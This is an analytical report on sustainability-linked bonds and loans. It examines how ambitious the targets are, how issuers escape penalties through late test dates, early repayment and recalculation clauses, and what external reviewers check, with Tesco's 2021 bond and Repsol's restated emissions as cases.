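Investors can't easily tell which targets are hard. Suppose two companies sell bonds with a 25 basis point step-up that would last three years, which comes to 75 cents for each 100 dollars of debt. One company has a 10% chance of missing its target, so its promise is worth 7.5 cents. The other has a 50% chance, so its promise is worth 37.5 cents. Investors who can't tell them apart will pay about 22.5 cents for either, the average of the two. The company with the easy target gains 15 cents, while the company with the hard target loses 15 and would do better to choose an easier target or sell an ordinary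 bond.

As companies with demanding targets leave the market, the average promise is worth less, so investors pay less for it and more companies leave. Bouzidi, who advised Chile on its first sustainability-linked bond, warned of this in Euromoney's *Will complacent SLB structures wreck the market?*, saying that bad deals would multiply and good ones would stay away.

The borrower knows which plants it will close and what next year's figures will probably look like, while investors have a few years of published data and not much time. Even GlobalCapital's *In defence of SLBs* concedes that investors find it difficult and slow to judge whether a target will be demanding for the borrower.

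An issuer with ambitious targets has no accepted way to prove that they are ambitious. Under ICMA's principles, targets should be ambitious, but the principles provide no scale for measuring this. Approval from the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate targets, is not sufficient proof, as Chanel's approved targets show. In June 2025, the World Bank launched an online tool that grades governments' targets for ambition and feasibility, using data from 213 economies. However, users choose which countries to compare themselves with, so a government could make its targets look more ambitious by choosing countries that are progressing slowly (GlobalCapital's *African states prepare sustainability-linked debt to win investors* (2025)).

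The Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute proposes that an ambitious bond should have a 50% chance of missing its target, and that the chance of a step-up should be worth one dollar per 100 dollars of debt. Ignoring discounting, the possible step-ups would have to total two dollars per 100 dollars of debt, for example 50 basis points a year for four years, which is far above the usual terms. The institute accepts that some bonds lack the data for this calculation. A 50% chance of failure is also a doubtful measure of ambition, because a company with erratic results could have that chance of missing a trivial target.

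Banks could insist on harder targets, but they earn fees when a deal goes ahead. In its review of the loan market, quoted in Investment Magazine, the FCA found that some banks also linked pay to the volume of their ESG financing, and warned that this could encourage them to accept weak targets.

### Are targets getting harder?

There is some evidence that targets are becoming more demanding. The share of new sustainability-linked bonds that passed the Climate Bonds Initiative's tests rose to 35% by value in the first eleven months of 2023, partly because companies returning to the market set better targets. The most important example is Enel, the largest issuer. In 2023 it sold its first bond that passed, after almost all its earlier ones had failed because they left out important emissions. Snam, an Italian gas network company, had already met its 2030 target for direct emissions by 2023.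 Its next bond, in February 2024, also covered scope 3 emissions, except those from the gas it transports for others.

The change in food and agriculture was larger. Companies in that industry sold $7.3 billion of bonds that left out important emissions in 2021, and none in 2023. Sales of aligned bonds rose from zero to $3.8 billion over the same period. Loan targets may have improved too. The FCA told banks in August 2025 that targets had become better matched to borrowers' businesses since 2023, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA follow up letter outlining developments and concerns about sustainability-linked loans market* (2025).

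But some of the rise in 2023 came from Chile, which sold five of its six bonds that year and whose targets had to match only its own pledge. The average can also improve when companies with weak targets stop selling these bonds, even if no company sets a better target. *Sustainability-linked bond market at a crossroads* (2025), a review of 48 euro bonds by the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, found that far fewer companies had targets for scope 3 than for scopes 1 and 2. Enel and Snam show that a repeat issuer can tighten its targets, but two companies are weak evidence that most do.

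Not all the older targets were easy, either. In 2024 illuminem cited an analysis of 24 bonds from 19 issuers, in which three companies were likely to miss their targets that year and another four had only an even chance of meeting them. The historical estimates by Feldhütter and colleagues also imply that many borrowers faced a real risk of missing their targets.

A target can also be too hard. The World Bank considered a target of electricity for every rural household and found that no country had achieved this within seven years. A borrower that expects to fail whatever it does has little reason to try, and the step-up is then, in effect, ordinary interest charged later.

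A borrower's incentive depends on how much its effort changes its chance of meeting the target. The example bond from the previous section carries a 2.5 million euro penalty for missing the target. If an investment in cleaner equipment raises the chance of meeting it from 40% to 70%, the investment saves the company an expected 750,000 euros. If the target is so hard that the same investment raises the chance only from 2% to 5%, or so easy that the chance rises only from 95% to 98%, the expected saving is 75,000 euros.

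Uruguay's 2022 bond sets two levels for each indicator. The government pays 15 basis points more if it misses the lower level and 15 less if it reaches the higher one, so it has something to gain or lose over a wider range of results. It was still hard to judge how demanding the targets were. When Uruguay sold the bond, the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute thought a discount more likely than a penalty. About a year later, after poor emissions data, it thought a penalty more likely.

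## Can the borrower escape the penalty through early repayment or late testing?

A borrower can miss a demanding target and still pay little or nothing extra, depending on when the target is tested and when the contract allows early repayment. A late test date, called the observation date, leaves few coupons at the higher rate, and the issuer may be able to avoid those altogether by exercising a call option, which is the right to repay early.

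The table shows three versions of the 500 million euro, seven-year bond described earlier. The company misses its target in all three, and a step-up of 25 basis points costs it 1.25 million euros a year.

| End of year | Test in year 4 | Test in year 6 | Test in year 4, then early repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Ordinary coupon | Ordinary coupon | Ordinary coupon |
| 4 | Ordinary coupon, missed target | Ordinary coupon | Ordinary coupon, missed target, repayment |
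| 5 | Higher coupon | Ordinary coupon | None |
| 6 | Higher coupon | Ordinary coupon, missed target | None |
| 7 | Higher coupon, repayment | Higher coupon, repayment | None |
| Total penalty | €3.75 million | €1.25 million | Nothing |

Moving the test from year 4 to year 6 cuts the maximum penalty by two-thirds, although the company can still advertise a step-up of 25 basis points. With a label premium of 9 basis points, a company that was certain to miss its target would lose 600,000 euros with the year 4 test and gain 1.9 million euros with the year 6 test.

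Real contracts also leave a gap between the test and the higher rate. ICMA lists separate dates for the test, the published result, the start of the higher rate and the first payment at that rate. For Repsol the gap lasted about six months. Under some bonds, a company that has missed its target can repay before the higher rate starts. Latham & Watkins' *Sustainability-Linked Bond Issuers Miss Sustainability Targets* (2023) warns that the market generally takes a poor view of companies that do this.

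### When is early repayment worth it?

Many call options don't help a company avoid the penalty. A clean-up call applies only in the last three months or so of a bond's life. Under a make-whole call, the company must pay investors the present value of all the coupons they would have received, which should include the step-up. But when the research firm Covenant Review looked at 14 sustainability-linked bonds in 2021, it couldn't tell from the wording of six of them whether the make-whole calculation used the higher rate, according to Free Writings (2023).

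The useful kind of call lets the company repay the bond at a set price, often close to the sum borrowed. The company usually has to borrow again to do this. Suppose the example bond has a coupon of 2.5% and new debt costs 4.5%. Calling the bond after year 4 would avoid 3.75 million euros of penalties but add 30 million euros of ordinary interest over the next three years. Companies that sold bonds at low rates in 2021 therefore had little reason to call them to avoid the penalty after rates rose in 2022. If new debt also cost 2.5%, the call would save the whole penalty, minus fees and any premium in the call price.

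### What do the contracts look like?

In the World Bank working paper *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, Ul Haq and Doumbia (2022) examined 208 bonds, nearly all those on the market by the end of 2021. For each target, they divided the time from issue to the test by the time from issue to maturity. They also recorded whether the bond had a call that could reduce the penalty, leaving out clean-up and make-whole calls. Their regressions controlled for the bond's credit grade, size and maturity, and for the issuer's assets, debt and stock-market listing.

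The table gives their estimates with all these controls. "Points" means percentage points of the bond's life in the middle column and of probability in the last column.

| Difference between bonds | Timing of the test | Chance of a call that can cut the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Step-up instead of another incentive | 13 points later than for step-downs | 11 points higher, but only weakly significant |
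| An extra 25 basis points of step-up | About 11 points later | No reliable difference |
| Investment grade instead of speculative grade | 10 points later | 16 points lower |
| An extra 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year | 1.3 points later | No reliable difference |

Without controls, the average test came 57% of the way through the bond's life for step-ups (penalties) and 36% for step-downs (rewards). On a seven-year bond, that is about four years in for a penalty and two and a half for a reward, which is the timing a company trying to save money would choose. But the sample had only 19 step-downs, from at most eight bonds, so the comparison is fragile.

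The average step-up bond resembles the first version in the worked example. Its test also falls within the limit recommended in ICMA's *Sustainability-Linked Bond Principles Related Questions* (2022), which for a ten-year bond is about year 5 to 7 at the latest. Some bonds are tested much later. IFC's *Making Sustainability-Linked Bonds More Impactful* (2023), a summary of the study by the World Bank's private-sector arm, notes that some tests come in the last tenth of the bond's life. On a seven-year bond with annual coupons, that leaves at most one coupon to which the step-up can apply.

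It matters more that larger penalties tend to come with later tests. On the study's simplest estimate, a seven-year bond with a 25 basis point step-up has its test just after year 4, and one with a 50 basis point step-up has it near the end of year 5. The later date cancels roughly half of the increase in total penalty that the larger step-up would otherwise bring, so an investor who compares only the step-ups would overestimate the difference between the two bonds.

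Ul Haq and Doumbia found that 65% of sustainability-linked bonds were callable, against 23% of corporate green bonds and 12% of other corporate bonds, but only 40 bonds, or 19%, had a call that could reduce the penalty. Bonds with only step-ups accounted for 74% of those 40, which Ul Haq and Doumbia present as support for their theory. But such bonds also made up 74% of the whole sample, so a difference appeared only after the researchers controlled for the issuer.

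Credit grade is a much better predictor. Among speculative-grade bonds, which come from companies with a higher risk of default, 46% had a penalty-reducing call, compared with 11% of investment-grade bonds. Investment-grade bonds had later tests instead, so the two devices mostly appear in different parts of the market.

According to the paper's abstract, high emitters are more likely to use these loopholes. The results support this only for late tests, and the effect is small. Emitting an extra 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which is close to the average gap between speculative-grade and investment-grade issuers, is associated with a test about a month later on a seven-year bond. The difference in timing approaches a year only when one company emits 100 million tonnes more than another. After accounting for credit grade, high emitters were no more likely to have call options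 in their bonds, although speculative-grade issuers do emit more on average.

### Is there an innocent explanation?

Riskier companies usually want the right to repay a bond early, whether or not it has a sustainability target, so that they can refinance more cheaply if their credit rating improves. *High Yield Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (2023), guidance from ICMA and ELFA, a European association of investors in speculative-grade debt, treats early repayment rights as typical of these bonds.

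The results with controls fit this explanation fairly well. Credit grade strongly predicts calls, while the effect of a step-up changes sign depending on which other controls are included. A fairer test would compare sustainability-linked bonds with similar ordinary bonds. According to the Climate Bonds Initiative, the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute did this in 2023 and found no material difference in how many were callable, and similar first call dates. This makes the 65% against 12% comparison much weaker evidence.

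Ul Haq and Doumbia also cite the timing of first call dates as evidence of intent. Among step-up bonds with a penalty-reducing call, about a third first became callable in the six months after the test, more than in any other six-month period. A company that had missed its target would want to redeem the bond then. But ICMA tells issuers to schedule the test before the first call date, so an issuer following that guidance in good faith could end up with similar dates.

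A company can use an ordinary call option to avoid the penalty, whatever its reason for including the option. InvestmentNews' *ESG-linked bonds add clauses that let them escape financial penalties* (2023) reports that BloombergNEF, a research firm, found that a quarter of 111 bonds could be redeemed before any penalty began. The Climate Bonds Initiative counted differently and found that about 20% of callable bonds had a call date before the test, with gaps ranging from 14 days to almost five years. Investors don't seem to have charged for this. Kölbel and Lambillon's January 2022 draft found a larger label premium on callable bonds, though its premium estimates were much higher than the later version's.

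A test can also come late in a bond's life without anyone having tried to weaken the penalty. Companies tend to set climate targets for round years such as 2025 and 2030, and their bonds use the same dates. More than 250 bonds had a target deadline in 2025, compared with about 24 the year before (Bloomberg Tax's *Hundreds of Companies Have to Meet ESG Goals This Year or* (2025)). If a company sold three bonds at the start of 2021, all with a test at the end of 2025, the test would come 50% of the way through a ten-year bond, 71% through a seven-year bond and 83% through a six-year bond.

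Ul Haq and Doumbia controlled for the bond's maturity, which captures part of this effect, but not for the target year or the issuer's industry. Heavy industries may have more targets for 2030. Late tests could also lead to large penalties, since a company with only one or two coupons left after its target date may offer a bigger step-up to compensate. Holcim's 75 basis points for about a year, discussed earlier, could be an example.

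The study shows that many contracts have dates that weaken the penalty, but not why companies chose those dates. The bonds were also too new to show how often companies call them early to avoid a step-up.

### How can a contract close the gaps?

The most direct way to stop a company from escaping the penalty through early repayment is to raise the call price. ICMA's 2022 guidance tells issuers to test at least one target before the bond becomes callable. If that isn't feasible, investors will probably expect a call price that assumes the company missed its target. ELFA and ICMA suggest that one way to calculate the price after a miss is to add all the extra interest the company would have paid if the bond had run to maturity. On the example bond, a company that called after missing the year 4 test would pay the full 3.75 million euros of extra interest, making the call price 100.75 for every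 100 it borrowed.

Braskem Idesa, a Mexican petrochemical company, sold a bond with a weaker version of this term. If it calls the bond while its targets are unmet, it pays about 0.2% above the normal call price. On the example bond, the same term would cost the borrower 1 million euros, less than a third of the penalty it would replace. Constellium, an aluminium company, sold a bond that adds nothing to the call price when targets are unmet.

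In Ul Haq and Doumbia's sample, fewer than half of the step-up bonds with penalty-reducing calls charged extra for calling with a target unmet, and only 7.5% did so for a call before the test, though data were missing for 12 bonds. The average charge was a single payment of 15.4 basis points, compared with an average step-up of 31.2 basis points a year. A company could therefore avoid the penalty by paying about what six months of it would cost.

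If the call price assumes a miss, a company on course to meet its target must pay as if it had failed. Testing the target before the first call date avoids this, but if the company misses, the call price must still include the remaining step-ups.

A redemption premium addresses both early repayment and late testing, because it is a fixed percentage of the debt and doesn't depend on how many coupons are left after the test. In Ul Haq and Doumbia's sample, every bond with such a premium required the company to pay it in full if it repaid early with its target unmet, whether before or after the test date. Wallenius, a shipping company, has a bond with a premium of 150 basis points. On 500 million euros of debt, that would be 7.5 million euros, the same as a 25 basis point step-up over six years. Modulaire, which supplies portable buildings, combined a redemption premium with a step-up on the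 same target.

But the delay weakens the penalty. At a discount rate of 4%, 7.5 million euros due in seven years costs the company only about 5.7 million in today's money, and managers who expect to have left by then may care even less about it.

With several test dates, part of the penalty can apply sooner. The example bond could have tests at the end of years 3 and 5, each with a step-up of 12.5 basis points. The maximum penalty would still be 3.75 million euros, but the company would have money at stake a year earlier and would still have a financial reason to improve after the first test. Axpo's bonds had targets of 1,500 megawatts of new renewable capacity by September 2024 and 2,300 by September 2025, according to Net Zero Investor's *Swiss energy producer Axpo misses SLB targets, triggers coupon step-up*.

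The Climate Bonds Initiative found that 15% of bonds had more than one test date for the same indicator. Some of these bonds cancel the first step-up if the company meets the second target, which rewards it for catching up.

Even when a bond has a series of tests, the company can still avoid the later ones by repaying early. ICMA asks for only one test before the first call, so a company could pass an easy early test and then repay the bond before a harder one. This would cost nothing extra unless the call price accounts for the remaining targets.

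## Can the target be changed after the contract is signed?

The target can often be changed. Many sustainability-linked bonds have a recalculation clause that lets the issuer change the baseline, the indicator or the target after certain events. Latham & Watkins called these clauses "fairly prevalent" in 2023. The parties to a loan can change its targets whenever enough lenders agree. NatWest's *SLB target misses aren't necessarily a negative* expected few misses because 86% of the bonds NatWest tracked were on course to meet their targets at the end of 2022, and because many had "re-benchmarking flexibility". The second reason should worry investors, because a target is worth very little if it changes when the issuer is about to miss it.

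### Why do baselines go out of date?

A company's emissions rise or fall when it buys or sells a business. The Climate Bonds Initiative gives the example of a company that sells part of its business and lowers its baseline from 8,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to 7,000, and its target from 4,000 to 3,300. If it had left both figures unchanged, the sale would have taken it a quarter of the way to its target, even if the business emitted just as much under its new owner. The new figures require it to cut emissions from its remaining business by 53%, compared with 50% under the original target.

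Intensity targets have the same problem. Suppose a company has two plants with equal output, one emitting 0.9 tonnes per tonne of product and the other 0.5, for an average of 0.7. If it sells the dirtier plant, its average falls by 29%, though neither plant has changed. If a company that owns only the cleaner plant buys the dirtier one, its average rises by 40%, and it may owe a penalty even though the purchase did not increase global emissions. Recalculating the baseline for the plants the company now owns removes both distortions.

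Companies also change how they calculate their results, sometimes because better data become available. Repsol met its target under a new method but narrowly missed it under the old one. The old method's result works out at about 69.2 grams per megajoule, compared with 65.1 under the new one. The 16.3% cut that Repsol reported under the new method implies a baseline of about 77.8 grams, almost the same as before, so the new method lowered the final figure by about four grams and the baseline by practically nothing. There may be a good explanation, for instance that the partly owned businesses had grown or become cleaner since 2016, but bondholders could ask for one only because Repsol published both results.

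Government decisions can also make a target harder to meet. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, some governments turned to coal as a temporary substitute for Russian gas, and Latham & Watkins note that this affected some issuers' targets. A power company can miss its target through no choice of its managers if its government wants it to burn more coal.

### Who has to agree to a change in a bond?

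An issuer that wants to change its target has to ask its bondholders to vote on it, unless the bond has a recalculation clause, which investors accepted when they bought the bond. As of May 2023, Latham & Watkins had not seen any issuer ask for a vote on a sustainability target, though they expected some might, such as a utility that had to spend its renewable energy budget on securing gas.

ICMA's principles leave most decisions about changing a target to the issuer. The issuer "may" include terms for large mergers, extreme events and drastic changes in regulation or technology, and it should disclose when it will recalculate a baseline. If the issuer makes a material change after issue, ICMA encourages an outside review but doesn't require one. The principles do require a yearly outside check of results, so a firm could correctly confirm that a company had met its target even if no independent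 party had reviewed the target since the company changed it.

| Type of change | Who agrees to it | Outside review of the new target |
|---|---|---|
| Bond with a recalculation clause | The issuer alone, within the terms of the clause | Voluntary, unless the contract requires it |
| Bond without one | The issuer and a vote of bondholders | Voluntary, unless the contract requires it |
| Loan | The borrower and its lenders, by whatever majority the contract sets | Depends on the contract |

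The Climate Bonds Initiative singles out two types of clause as a threat to credibility. One excuses the issuer from the penalty if it misses the target because of a change in laws, regulations, rules or policies. The other lets the issuer leave later acquisitions and certain investments out of the calculation.

The change-of-law clause is the more dangerous of the two, because it can cancel the whole penalty even when the new law caused only part of the miss. Bondholders would then have little recourse because, as Latham & Watkins point out, missing a target isn't a default and the step-up is the only remedy in the contract. The exclusion for acquisitions is easier to defend, since a company shouldn't pay a penalty for buying a high-emitting plant that it plans to clean up. But the company could also move production to the new plant and report lower emissions from the old ones. The Climate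 Bonds Initiative would prefer companies to publish clear restatements that include acquisitions.

In practice, restatements are often unclear. When the Climate Bonds Initiative checked the 50 largest corporate issuers, several had restated their emissions without explaining how this affected the targets on their existing bonds. About two seemed not to have mentioned the restatement in their reports. Some companies' bond documents also gave different targets from their websites or annual reports. This looked more like carelessness than strategy, since the differences didn't seem to help the issuer.

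ICMA has asked for more disclosure about mergers and acquisitions that help a company reach its target, according to Responsible Investor's *ICMA calls for better disclosure on M&A activity and SLB targets*. ICMA's September 2023 guidance also covers targets that are meant to move, such as a promise to stay in the top quarter of an industry. ICMA accepts these if the calculation is specific and repeatable, but discourages wording that leaves room for interpretation, for example about which companies to compare after two competitors merge.

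### How do loans change?

Annual tests give the parties to a loan a regular occasion to revisit its targets. Some contracts set every year's target at signing, while others let the parties agree on later targets during the loan. The second approach keeps targets up to date but can discourage effort. Suppose a borrower with a 500 million euro loan and a five basis point ratchet could beat this year's target by a wide margin. It would earn 250,000 euros for passing, whatever the margin. If its lenders responded with a much harder target next year and it failed, it would lose the same amount. It would do better to pass narrowly and save some of the improvement for later.

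Some borrowers sign a loan before they have any targets, with a clause that lets them add targets later. This is harmless if the loan has no discount and no sustainability-linked label until then. But if the borrower can advertise the loan as sustainability-linked from the first day, it already has much of what it wanted and little reason to accept a hard target.

Lenders holding two-thirds of a large European loan can usually approve most changes to it, but cutting the margin normally needs every lender's consent. Changing a sustainability target falls between these two cases, because an easier target can lead to a lower margin. The LMA's 2023 model terms, which Slaughter and May explains for borrowers, therefore have a separate clause on "Sustainability amendments". If a contract lets a majority decide, lenders who mainly want to keep the customer can outvote those who care most about the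 target.

Changes can also add to a borrower's commitments. The network company euNetworks revised its loan to include two new targets, according to Telecompaper's *EuNetworks announces new sustainability targets in loans*. One concerns plans for considering sustainability at the start of major building projects. The other is continuous improvement in its score from GRESB, an outside benchmark, and has the same weakness as the ratings-based targets described earlier.

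If the parties can't agree on a target, or the borrower stops reporting, the loan can lose its label. The LMA's model terms call this a "Declassification Event" and treat it separately from events of default, so the borrower doesn't have to repay early. The loan normally continues as an ordinary one, without the margin adjustment or the right to advertise it as sustainability-linked. Slaughter and May note that lenders can also disagree about whether a loan deserves the label in the first place, because each bank has its own policy.

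A borrower can pay less if its loan loses the sustainability-linked label than if it keeps the label and misses its targets. On the example loan, a borrower that expects to miss its targets every year would pay an extra 250,000 euros annually, but nothing extra if the loan lost its label and went back to the ordinary margin. A contract can prevent this by keeping the margin at the higher rate after declassification, at least when the borrower caused it.

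### Do markets reward a borrower for binding itself?

If investors valued commitments that are hard to escape, a company could borrow more cheaply by accepting a stricter contract. Long and colleagues tested this by scoring how enforceable each bond's contract was.

In an earlier draft, Long and colleagues explain how they built the score. They converted the bond documents to text, split it into sentences and looked for a mechanism that triggers the penalty, a duty to have results checked by an outsider, and a duty to report. A contract got credit only for clear and binding obligations, not for hopes or intentions. They added up the components and standardised the total to compare each bond with others in the same month. They recorded the size of the step-up and the precision of the target separately from the score.

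The 2026 version compared each sustainability-linked bond with an ordinary bond from the same issuer or its parent company. A contract that scored one standard deviation higher had a spread 3.7 to 10.0 basis points lower, relative to the ordinary bond. On a 500 million euro bond, that is a saving of 185,000 to 500,000 euros a year.

The result is fragile, though. It weakens under stricter matching, the estimates are only marginally precise, and without the matched bonds the index had no precise relationship with spreads. Because 92% of the bonds had all three kinds of provision, much of the comparison must depend on the remaining 8% or on finer differences in wording.

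Earlier versions found far larger effects. Long, Mohaddes and Ul Haq's *Beyond Green Claims* put the reduction at 70 to 75 basis points, and another draft put it at about 50. Both tracked the same bonds as issuers published new documents, instead of comparing them with ordinary bonds. The larger estimate was hard to believe because the typical bond in that sample had a total spread of only 150 to 180 basis points, and a somewhat better-drafted contract is unlikely to remove nearly half of that.

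Long and colleagues don't claim that stricter contracts cause cheaper borrowing, because companies choose their own contracts. A company that expects to meet its target has less to fear from a strict contract, and investors may like its bonds for other reasons. Comparing two bonds from the same company removes most differences in default risk, but not in how popular the company is with sustainability-minded investors.

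Even if the effect is causal, it might not be a reward for commitment. Investors should pay more for a step-up that they can collect. A 39% chance of an extra 25 basis points in the last two years of a seven-year bond is worth about 2.8 basis points a year, not far below the lower estimate of the saving, 3.7. Investors may therefore be providing part of the saving as advance payment for penalties that a weaker contract would have let the company avoid.

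The index, as the draft describes it, also doesn't cover recalculation clauses. A bond could get full marks for its penalty, reporting and outside checks even if the issuer can rewrite the baseline. So the study is weak evidence that investors pay a little for enforceable contracts, and it doesn't show whether they would pay for a target the issuer can't change.

### How much flexibility should a contract allow?

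A contract with no recalculation clause can penalise a company for a merger, or reward it for selling its dirtiest plant. The company also has to pay more if a war or new law makes it miss its target. Enel blamed much of its shortfall on the effects of the war in Ukraine, but its bondholders still got the higher coupon. Enel had agreed to payments that depended on the result, so investors didn't have to work out how much of the miss was its own fault.

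A loose clause is less simple, and it can lower the expected penalty while the advertised step-up stays at 25 basis points. Suppose the company in the worked example has a 40% chance of missing its target, which would cost it 2.5 million euros. The expected penalty is 1 million euros. If the clause lets the company excuse half of those misses, the expected penalty falls to 500,000 euros.

If the contract lets the issuer choose whether to recalculate its baseline, the issuer can recalculate after buying a dirty plant and leave the baseline unchanged after selling one. The contract can remove that advantage by requiring recalculation in both cases and specifying the formula. The formula could apply only to deals that move the baseline by more than, say, 5%, to avoid constant small revisions. This approach works well for mergers and disposals because the emissions of the business that changed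 hands are usually known.

New measurement methods are harder to plan for, since nobody can write a formula for a method that doesn't exist yet. The simplest protection is to base the penalty on the old method until the bond matures and publish the new method's result beside it. According to the Climate Bonds Initiative, the Italian gas network company Snam reports both its actual performance and a like-for-like figure that adjusts for outside factors. If the old calculation becomes impossible, an outside reviewer could confirm that the new target is at least as demanding, and bondholders could have a limited time to object.

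No formula can cover every change, so the contract needs a default outcome. ICMA asks issuers to explain what happens if a target can't be calculated, but doesn't say what should happen. If the company then owes the step-up, it has good reason to choose an indicator that will last and to keep the old data. If it owes nothing, it gains from letting the measurement break down. That risk would be greater with an indicator taken from an AI developer's safety framework, which the developer can usually rewrite by itself. Making the company pay will sometimes be unfair to it, but it can allow for that in the price before it signs, and it knows better than its investors which of its measurements are likely to change.

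## Who checks the targets and the reported results?

A sustainability-linked bond or loan can have two outside checks. Before the deal, the company can pay a reviewer for a second-party opinion on whether the indicator is relevant and the target ambitious. Afterwards, an auditor or consultant carries out external verification, which tests whether the company has reported its results correctly. The verifier does not assess whether the target was too easy. If Chanel's supply-chain emissions had stayed at their 2020 level until 2030, for example, a verifier would have correctly confirmed that the company met its target.

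### What do the principles require?

Both sets of voluntary principles require verification but only recommend an opinion. In the 2025 loan principles, the LMA uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Slaughter and May explain that reviewers had asked for more precise wording to help them judge whether a loan complied.

| | Bonds | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion before the deal | Recommended | Recommended "where deemed appropriate" |
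| If there is no opinion | Issuer should have or develop its own expertise, and document it for investors | Borrower should do the same, and share the documents with lenders on request |
| Verification of results | Required every year and for any test that could change the bond's terms | Required for any test that could change the loan's terms |
| Who sees the verification | The public | The lenders, and the public "where appropriate" |

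A company can therefore follow either set of principles without an outside reviewer judging its target. ICMA especially recommends an opinion where there is no clear benchmark, which is also where a company has the most freedom to choose an easy target.

The loan associations' *External Review Guidance for Green, Social, and Sustainability-Linked Loans* (2024) distinguishes complete opinions, which assess all five core components of the principles, from partial ones, which assess only some. In exceptional cases, it also allows the borrower to get the opinion after signing, though the borrower may then have to wait for it before advertising the loan as sustainability-linked.

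### What did Tesco's reviewer assess?

Tesco, the British supermarket company, sold a 750 million euro sustainability-linked bond in January 2021. The coupon was 0.375% and would rise by 25 basis points if Tesco failed to cut its scope 1 and 2 emissions by 60% by its 2025–26 financial year, according to its lawyers, Freshfields (2021). Missing the target would have cost Tesco 1.875 million euros a year.

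Sustainalytics, whose rating had set the interest on Philips' 2017 loan, finished its opinion on Tesco's bond four weeks before the sale. Its *Second-Party Opinion Tesco Sustainability-Linked Bond* (2020) assesses all five core components of ICMA's principles and concludes that Tesco's plans matched the principles. It rates the targets "ambitious" and the indicator "adequate", noting that the indicator leaves out scope 3 emissions.

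Sustainalytics based its rating for ambition on the Science Based Targets initiative's approval of Tesco's 2025 target as consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C. It added that Tesco was one of only 15 companies in its sector committed to such targets. It printed Tesco's past emissions but didn't mention the recent pace of cuts among its reasons. Emissions had fallen by about 16% a year in the four years to 2019–20, from 2.29 million tonnes to 1.15 million. To reach the target of about 917,000 tonnes in another six years, Tesco needed to cut them by less than 4% a year.

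That slowdown doesn't prove the target was easy, because the first cuts are often the cheapest. But it deserved some discussion. S&P Global, which also writes these opinions, says in *What are Second Party Opinions?* that it considers whether reaching the target would significantly improve the issuer's performance.

The opinion gives a second figure for Tesco's progress by 2019–20, a cut of 37%. According to a footnote, this figure was calculated before Tesco revised its baseline to exclude the businesses it was selling in Asia and Poland. Sustainalytics didn't show how the revision raised the figure from 37% to 50%. Even on the lower figure, Tesco could have made slower progress from then on and still met the target.

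Another gap concerns Tesco's electricity. In its 2020 opinion, Sustainalytics counted a commitment to use only renewable electricity by 2030 as part of the company's strategy for meeting its targets. According to Tesco's *Sustainability Report 2026* (2026), the company reached that goal in 2020, partly by buying renewable energy certificates.

Sustainalytics didn't assess the size of the penalty, because Tesco was going to set it separately for each bond. It approved the general idea of a higher coupon or a final payment without knowing how much money would be at stake or for how long. It also didn't measure Tesco's emissions, and Tesco remained responsible for supplying complete and accurate information.

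The indicator's largest omission was scope 3 emissions. The scope 1 and 2 emissions it covered made up only about 1% of Tesco's total of 68.1 million tonnes in 2025–26. Even the higher scope 1 and 2 emissions of 2019–20 would have been less than 2% of that total. Sustainalytics described scope 1 and 2 as about two-thirds of the emissions from Tesco's own operations, which makes the indicator sound broad.

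Tesco comfortably met the target, with a cut of 68%. An outsider can check that percentage by comparing the 734,003 tonnes Tesco reported for 2025–26 with the baseline in the 2020 opinion. Checking the reported tonnage requires access to the company's records, which is why the contract needs a verifier.

### How much confidence does verification give?

Verifiers usually offer one of two levels of confidence, called limited and reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, the verifier questions the company about its methods, looks for odd patterns and usually tests a sample of the underlying data. The verifier then reports finding nothing to suggest that the figure is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the verifier examines more of the data and the procedures behind them, and concludes that the figure is materially right. A normal audit of a company's accounts gives reasonable assurance.

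Both sets of principles accept either level of assurance. The *External Review Guidance* says that limited assurance is the most common standard in the loan market, but that even this isn't possible for every indicator. JD Supra's *Unlocking Sustainability-Linked Loans* notes that the content of verification reports also varies from deal to deal.

The level of assurance matters most when a result is close to the target. Tesco would have missed its target only if its true emissions had been 25% higher than it reported, and even a light check should detect an error that large. Repsol reported 65.1 grams per megajoule against a limit of 68.4, so it would have missed its target if the true figure had been about 5% higher. A contract could require limited assurance in ordinary years and reasonable assurance in the year that decides the coupon, or whenever the result falls within, say, 10% of the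 target.

More thorough testing wouldn't settle whether the company chose a fair method. Repsol's old and new methods gave opposite results, and a verifier could have confirmed that the company had applied each one correctly. Tesco uses the "market-based" method for electricity, under which buying renewable certificates can reduce a company's reported emissions even if the power it physically uses comes from an ordinary grid. In 2025–26 Tesco's own generation and long-term purchase contracts covered 24% of its electricity demand, and it relied on certificates for much of the rest. Verifying Tesco's reported emissions from electricity means checking that it followed the rules for certificates, and doesn't establish whether buying them reduced actual emissions.

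### What do the largest issuers disclose?

In its 2024 study, the Climate Bonds Initiative found that 48 of the 50 largest corporate issuers made their results public. Of the other two, State Grid Corporation of China kept its figures behind a paywall, and Picard, a French frozen-food retailer, gave them only to investors.

Investors can't always judge a published result. The Climate Bonds Initiative couldn't tell whether some bonds were on track, most often because the issuer hadn't disclosed the baseline. The second most common reason was an undisclosed target, and the third was a lack of public reporting.

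Most issuers explained why their results had changed but often didn't say how much each cause contributed, and a few gave no explanation. A 2% fall in emissions could come from better equipment, the sale of a dirty plant or the purchase of carbon credits, and only the first is clearly an improvement.

The study is less precise about the unclear restatements and mismatched targets described earlier. It names A2A, an Italian utility, and Braskem, a Brazilian petrochemical company, as examples of issuers whose bond documents and company reports gave different targets, but it doesn't give a total.

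Outside reviewers also check only part of what companies publish. Deloitte, for example, assured 15.7 million tonnes of Tesco's scope 3 emissions in 2025–26, less than a quarter of the total. The scope 3 figures don't affect Tesco's coupon, but investors need them to judge how much of the company's impact the bond covers.

These results probably make the market look better than it is. The 50 issuers had raised 53% of the money by the end of 2022 with only 28% of the bonds, and big companies can afford larger reporting departments. Two-thirds of the issuers had an A or A- for climate disclosure from CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data from companies, whereas almost half of all companies in CDP's scores got an F.

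### Does it matter that the issuer pays?

The issuer normally chooses and pays its reviewer. A reviewer that often calls targets weak may lose business to a more lenient competitor. Investors would benefit most from a strict opinion, but they aren't the reviewer's customers.

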